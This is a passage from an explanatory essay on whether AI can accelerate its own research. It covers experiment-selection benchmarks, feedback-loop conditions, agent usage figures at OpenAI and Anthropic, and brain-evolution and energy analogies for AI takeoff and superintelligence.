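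Final results have also improved more slowly than the multiplier. Scores after the full 40 hours, measured relative to the experts, doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are getting much faster at matching a good human result, but their lead over it isn't growing as quickly. The two measures have different units, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but the slower one matters more to a developer that wants better models rather than the same models sooner.

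The problems were easier to check than most real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. Nobody tested the experts under the same conditions. The models also didn't choose which problems to study, and none of the 540 submissions the researchers classified contained a truly new component. The experts' submissions didn't either, so the lack of new ideas may be due more to the problems than to the models.

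A single chip running one experiment at a time is also very different from a developer's cluster. A multiplier of 2 on this test means the same chip takes half the time, which doesn't necessarily mean half as many chips would be enough.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be to sustain itself. They measure ability on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The condition, in outline, is

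(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point) × (points per unit of efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1 and the last term at 6.5, with efficiency on a logarithmic scale. Each extra point of ability therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9%, so the feedback is roughly 60% as strong as it needs to be. They add that it appears to be getting stronger.

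Their calculation doesn't include improvements in the choice of experiments. On the TasteVal problems, the multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the same index, or about 15% more effective compute per point. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that this rate of improvement could make the feedback self-sustaining if AI directed every experiment and developers spent no research money on people. If a third of the spending still went to people, the feedback could not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

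That result assumes that the trend on one chip also holds for frontier research, which nobody has tested. It does show that the answer depends on more than the supply of chips. If people still have to do or supervise part of the work, that can weaken the feedback, just as a shortage of experiments can.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's records reveal

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed without help an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The tasks that researchers delegated also changed over this period, so part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

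AI agents' success varied a lot with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, as much as many researchers earn. This spending is on inference, so it counts as labour in the production function. These figures do not show how much compute the same researchers used for experiments.

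On average, each OpenAI researcher ran agents for 5.7 workdays per day, counting eight hours of running time as one workday. If an agent workday were as productive as a person's, labour would have risen from 1 to 6.7. In the worked example, output would then be 1.7 times as high with an elasticity of 0.5 and 3.2 times as high with an elasticity of 2. That difference would be noticeable, but agents still fail at more than half of the longer tasks, and The Rundown AI points out that running time is a poor measure of the quality of the work.

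The number of experiments is more relevant. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, and rose along with the use of coding agents. But the company's compute also increased substantially, so the record could reflect more chips, more labour or both. To show whether labour can substitute for compute, OpenAI would need to report how much progress each unit of experimental compute produced, and whether that rose as researchers used more agents.

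Human work may still be a tight limit, judging by Anthropic's figures. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, The Rundown AI reports. If AI could do that share of tasks in Tadepalli's model, even unlimited AI labour could make research only about 2.2 times as productive. The comparison is rough, because "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, probably mostly because of help from AI. A speed-up of that size is possible at any elasticity in the table, so we can't tell from it whether a shortage of experiments lies ahead.

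### How developers could measure substitution

Cunningham and colleagues consider the existing estimates of substitution between labour and compute inconclusive, and propose that developers run experiments on their own teams. A developer could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Using AI agents instead of extra people would make the experiments cheaper.

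The easiest method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But in the worked example, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and few managers could tell the difference. With ten times the labour, output would be 1.8 times as high in the first case and 4.3 times as high in the second. A company could not easily hire ten times as many researchers for a trial, but it could give some teams ten times as many agents and keep their compute for experiments the same.

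## Which lessons from brain energy carry over to AI?

Some writers look to human evolution for evidence of how ability changes with computing capacity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the growth of the human brain is a sign that extra brain tissue brought large benefits, which would make fast progress in AI more likely. Others argue that matching a brain would take more energy than the world can supply, or that brains are already so efficient that machines can't improve on them much.

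### Did brains grow because thinking paid better?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asks how much further improvement an AI could get from each improvement it makes to itself. If this ratio, *k*, is 0.5, a first gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. If *k* stays above 1, the gains compound. Yudkowsky looks for clues about *k* in the history of the hominin brain.

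The argument starts with how natural selection divides energy among organs, all of which can use ATP, the molecule that fuels cells. If an animal would have more offspring by using an extra unit of ATP in its immune system than in its brain, selection would favour moving energy from the brain to the immune system. The shift would stop once an extra unit was equally useful in both.

A mutation might let a brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were of little use, the animal's descendants should evolve smaller brains and use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominin brains instead grew and used more energy. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms, or ways for neurons to process information, made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. For example, more efficient lamps can lead people to use so much more light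 that they spend more on electricity.

The trouble is that more plentiful food would also have produced a larger brain that uses more energy, as the earlier cost-benefit model showed. Including algorithms in that model doesn't remove the problem. Suppose *N* neurons with algorithms of quality *A* add *b* × √(*AN*) to reproductive success and cost *c* × *N*. The best number of neurons is then

*N* = *b*² × *A* / (4 × *c*²)

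Algorithms four times as good lead to four times as many neurons, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, but halving the energy each neuron uses has the same effect.

Brain growth is evidence against a benefit that levels off quickly. If the benefit were a constant minus *b*/(*AN*), for example, the best number of neurons would be √(*b*/(*Ac*)), and algorithms four times as good would halve the brain. Brains could then have grown only if energy became much easier to obtain or thinking became more useful for some reason other than better algorithms.

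A defender of Yudkowsky could add that easier access to food should have enlarged every organ, but humans have small guts and little muscle, so something seems to have favoured the brain in particular. However, organs differ in how soon extra tissue stops being useful. A heart that already pumps enough blood gains little from growing, and a richer diet can shrink the gut. The pattern therefore favours the idea that larger brains became more useful, but doesn't rule out that they became easier to feed.

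Yudkowsky concedes that we can learn very little from the fossil record about the size of the returns. Difficult births may also have limited brain size, though Neanderthal brains were at least as large as ours. In a short summary of the paper, Yudkowsky adds that brain growth isn't direct evidence of how intelligence increases with brain size. Selection depends on reproduction, so the record combines the effect of brain size on ability with the effect of ability on reproduction. An AI developer needs to know only how brain size affects ability.

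The evolutionary record counts against the idea that each further step in ability always needs exponentially more hardware, since the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. But the brain's algorithms also improved as it grew, so the comparison doesn't show what four times the hardware would achieve by itself.

AI shows the same Jevons pattern. The compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling about sixfold a year, yet the compute developers use to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Cheaper computing and more investment also contributed, so better algorithms don't fully explain the growth here either.

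### Was human intelligence a sudden leap?

In *Technical AGI safety research outside AI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo lists 30 questions for people in other fields. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do about as wide a range of tasks as people can. In one question, Ngo asks for the best arguments for and against a discontinuous "takeoff", and how to think about the analogy with human evolution and the way intelligence scales with compute. Takeoff is the period in which AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, and it would be discontinuous if progress far exceeded what past trends suggest.

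Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that AI ability could jump suddenly. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards and share about 95% of their DNA, yet their abilities differ enormously, so a small change in a brain's design may make a very large difference. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies that selection for intelligence was weak for most of evolutionary history, and that ability may have risen steadily once selection became strong. Developers have been trying to make AI useful all along, so there is less reason to expect a similar jump.

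Better food is a third explanation. If hominins began to get more energy for the same effort, their brains could have started growing quickly without crossing any threshold in intelligence. The closest equivalent in AI would be a sharp fall in the price of chips.

It's also hard to say how much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is due to the brain. Yudkowsky points out that humans are more numerous and can pass on knowledge through language and writing. People reached the Moon by building on what earlier generations had learned, so the Moon landing doesn't measure what one brain can do. AI models train on that accumulated knowledge from the start, so it may not give them another jump in ability.

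Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, distinguishes the outer search for a good design from the inner algorithm it finds. Evolution searched among brain designs, and each brain then learned during its lifetime. In AI, human researchers do the outer search. An AI that does AI research can help with that search, whereas early humans couldn't redesign their own brains. Human evolution is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI could improve itself.

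Numerical estimates based on the analogy vary widely. A forecast by Ajeya Cotra considered, among other benchmarks, the computation a human brain does while growing up (about 10^24 operations) and the computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history (about 10^41). The largest known training run used 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 500 times the first figure and less than a trillionth of the second.

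### Limits that lapse when conditions change

Energy may have limited the brains of early humans without limiting anything engineers build. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, develop the general argument in the context of human enhancement, not AI. They start by asking why, if a change to the body would be an improvement, we haven't already evolved it.

They give three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed, so that an old compromise no longer suits us. We may want something other than to have as many offspring as possible. Or we may have tools and materials that evolution lacked.

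The brain is one of Bostrom and Sandberg's main examples of changed conditions. Food was often scarce for our ancestors, a large head made birth dangerous, and a longer childhood meant a greater risk of dying before adulthood. Many people now have plenty of food, access to caesarean sections and safer childhoods. Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that a treatment that slightly increased brain growth might now be beneficial, though it would have been harmful in the past.

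The argument applies even more strongly to AI systems, which never faced these limits. Data centres aren't limited by the size of a birth canal or the need to survive droughts on stored fat, and they can draw millions of times as much power as a brain.

But a limit can remain after one of the reasons for it has gone. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that saving energy is only one function of sleep, so plentiful food doesn't make it safe to sleep less. Similarly, AI is free from the limits on brains, but shortages of chips, electricity or money can still constrain it.

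### Would superintelligence need too much energy?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that energy will prevent AI from greatly surpassing people unless computers change radically. They estimate the power that a superintelligence would need by multiplying four numbers:

power = power of one brain × relative inefficiency of computers × number of brains to match × margin of superiority

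They estimate that the brain uses 12 W, less than the 15 to 25 W given earlier. The margin is 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

The inefficiency comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kW to simulate 10 million neurons, and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity. Scaling up to a human brain with 10,000 times as many neurons gives 2.7 GW. Running the simulation in real time, about 30,000 times faster, would multiply that again. Stiefel and Coggan arrive at an inefficiency of 2.7 × 10^13. To surpass one person, a machine would then need

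12 W × (2.7 × 10^13) × 1 × 3 ≈ 9.7 × 10^14 W

which is about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Surpassing all 8 billion people together would take 7.8 × 10^24 W, or about 2% of the Sun's entire output.

The paper divides 2.7 GW by 12 W and gets 9 × 10^8 instead of 2.25 × 10^8, so every result is four times too high. Correcting this hardly changes the conclusion, because surpassing one person would still take 200 times US generating capacity.

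A biological simulation is a seriously flawed measure of the computation that thinking requires. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more computation than adding two numbers. Similarly, a program that reproduces the chemistry of neurons does a lot of computation that the brain's abilities may not require. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must do as much computation as the brain. This excludes programs that reach the same result with less computation, so they assume most of what they set out to prove.

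They also exclude success in limited areas as evidence of human-like intelligence, so the AI models that matched human experts at choosing experiments don't count against their estimate. But by their method, simulating one human brain in real time on computers would take 81,000 GW, and the largest data centres draw about 1 GW. If today's models do even a small part of a person's mental work, the simulation must be a very poor guide to the energy those models need.

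Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) still repeat the estimate in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, as the energy needed to mimic a human brain. They use it to argue for studying how neurons save energy, a more modest claim that doesn't depend on superintelligence being out of reach.

### Are brains close to the physical limits?

In the forum post *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues almost the reverse, that computers can match the brain's efficiency but can't go far beyond it. If brains used a million times more energy than physics requires, computers could become a million times more efficient after matching them, which would allow a very fast takeoff. If brains are already near the physical limit, hardware would have little room left to improve after matching them.

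Cannell starts with the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At temperature *T*, with *k*_B a physical constant (Boltzmann's), it is

*k*_B × *T* × ln 2 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature

A switch this close to the minimum would be too slow or unreliable to be useful, so Cannell assumes that practical switches need roughly 5 to 50 times as much energy. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that every tile uses that much energy to pass on a bit. This gives a minimum of 0.1 to 1 W for the brain's wiring, and the calculations in its synapses add a similar amount. Since the whole brain uses between 10 and 20 W, Cannell concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

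The brain's slowness also saves energy. Cannell estimates that a brain-like machine using 10 W at a thousand steps a second would use about 10 MW at a billion steps a second, roughly the speed of a computer chip. A faster artificial mind would need correspondingly more power and cooling.

In 2023 a reader organised a contest to check these claims, which drew more than 100 comments. The announcement, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, noted that Cannell's limits apply only to ordinary computers, not to exotic designs that avoid erasing information. In the most concrete objection, a commenter calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable would lose less energy than the tile model allows. The organiser had once given a talk on Cannell's view but became "much more skeptical", and wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that the tile model is probably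 invalid. The organiser is a self-described layman, but one working cable that loses less energy than the model's supposed minimum is enough to refute it.

A commenter on the results objected to comparing a chip's arithmetic operations with the brain's synaptic operations. A chip's rating is the number of pairs of numbers it can multiply or add each second. A synaptic operation is an event inside a brain, and the amount of useful work a million of them perform isn't fixed. Even if each synaptic operation used as little energy as possible, another method might reach the same answer with fewer operations.

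Even if Cannell is right about the hardware, energy needn't hold AI back much. A large data centre drawing 1.1 GW could run 55 million copies of an AI as efficient as a 20 W brain. An AI a thousand times less efficient would use 20 kW, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is far less than most employers pay for skilled work. Limits on efficiency matter most where power is scarce, as in a battery-powered robot.

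### How much energy does a word take?

Comparing the energy per task avoids having to define an operation. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, does this for language. People speak about 200 words a minute, and the brain uses about 20 W, so

20 joules a second × 60 seconds / 200 words = 6 joules per word

Olin-Ammentorp used published measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, and counted two tokens as one word. The models used clearly less energy per word than the human brain.

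This result depends on serving many users at once. Fetching the model's weights from memory takes a lot of energy, but a chip that handles *b* requests together can fetch them once for all of them:

energy per token = *m* + *k* / *b*

Here *k* is the energy for fetching the weights, and *m* is the energy each request adds. If *k* were 10 joules and *m* were 0.1, a single user would need 10.1 joules per token, and 100 users served together would need 0.2 each. Larger batches also make each user wait longer. A brain stores its information in the synapses that use it, so it can work efficiently on a single task.

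Olin-Ammentorp compares brains and machines in other ways too.

| Measure | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per word | About 6 joules | Less, with many users at once |
| Operations per joule | 3.5–35 trillion | Under 3.5 trillion for most of 170 AI chips and systems |
| Memory | 59–590 terabytes | At most 0.288 terabytes in one of those systems |
| Energy for learning | 22 MWh for a whole body over 25 years | About the same for a model with 10 billion parameters |

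Words are a convenient unit but a poor measure of work. The brain's 6 joules per word also cover seeing, balancing and keeping the body alive. A model may generate thousands of words of reasoning before giving a short answer, and a larger model uses more energy per word. An hour of human thought takes 72,000 joules, enough for a model that uses 6 joules per word to generate 12,000 words. Whether 12,000 words would be enough to solve a problem that takes a person an hour depends on the task and the model.

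Comparing the energy used for learning favours people more. Training a leading model can take far more energy than training one with 10 billion parameters. A training run of 10^26 operations uses about 110 GWh at the New Carlisle data centre's power per chip and 40% of full speed. Five thousand people use that much energy in 25 years, or about 22 MWh each. However, the 22 MWh leaves out the millions of years of evolution that shaped the brains people inherit.

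### Comparing a body's budget with a developer's

The original argument from brains to AI was that compute is expensive and its supply is fixed, so more capable AI must take compute from other uses. Six comparisons are relevant to whether this argument is correct.

**Fixed or growing budgets.** The human energy budget grew at some point, and the largest AI developers' compute budgets have been growing about fourfold a year. The comparison holds here, but it undermines the argument that assumes a fixed budget. A developer's compute supply is nearly fixed only over weeks or months.

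In evolution, a larger brain spreads only if its benefits at each stage make up for the energy it uses. An AI developer, by contrast, can borrow billions of dollars and lose money for years in the hope of a later return, so it doesn't have to find savings before it grows. This weakens the inference from brains to AI, but a developer can't borrow indefinitely, and lenders may demand savings if revenue disappoints.

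Demand for AI compute can grow much faster than the human brain did. If the brain tripled over 2 million years, it grew by an average of about 0.0014% in each 25-year generation, so diet, gut and childhood had time to change with it. AI developers can want several times as much compute within a year, while a chip factory or a large grid connection can take longer to build. This difference in speed strengthens the case for temporary shortages but weakens any forecast of a permanent one, because today's chips and algorithms will soon be out of date.

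Every child has to grow a brain and learn from the beginning, whereas a developer can copy a trained model like any other large file. Some explanations of brain size involve slow growth or a mother's energy supply. These have no close equivalent when a developer adds more copies of a model, which weakens the inference from brains to AI. But each copy still needs chips to run.

Millions of people can share one AI model, whereas a brain serves only one body. Spread over 100 million users, the 110 GWh used in a large training run comes to 1.1 kWh each, about half of what a human body uses in a day. Sharing weakens the argument that AI needs too much energy, but it also adds to the competition between customers and researchers for chips. A robot that has to run its own model loses most of the benefit of sharing, so the lesson from brains applies to it more directly.

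Extra brain tissue burdens an animal mainly because it uses energy, whereas an AI developer spends much more on equipment than on electricity. The New Carlisle data centre cost about $35 billion, or $7 billion a year if it lasts five years. Running it at its full 1.1 GW would use about $680 million of electricity a year at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total annual cost by only about 9%. This weakens the inference from brains to AI, though a developer that can't get a grid connection still can't use its chips, whatever the price of electricity.
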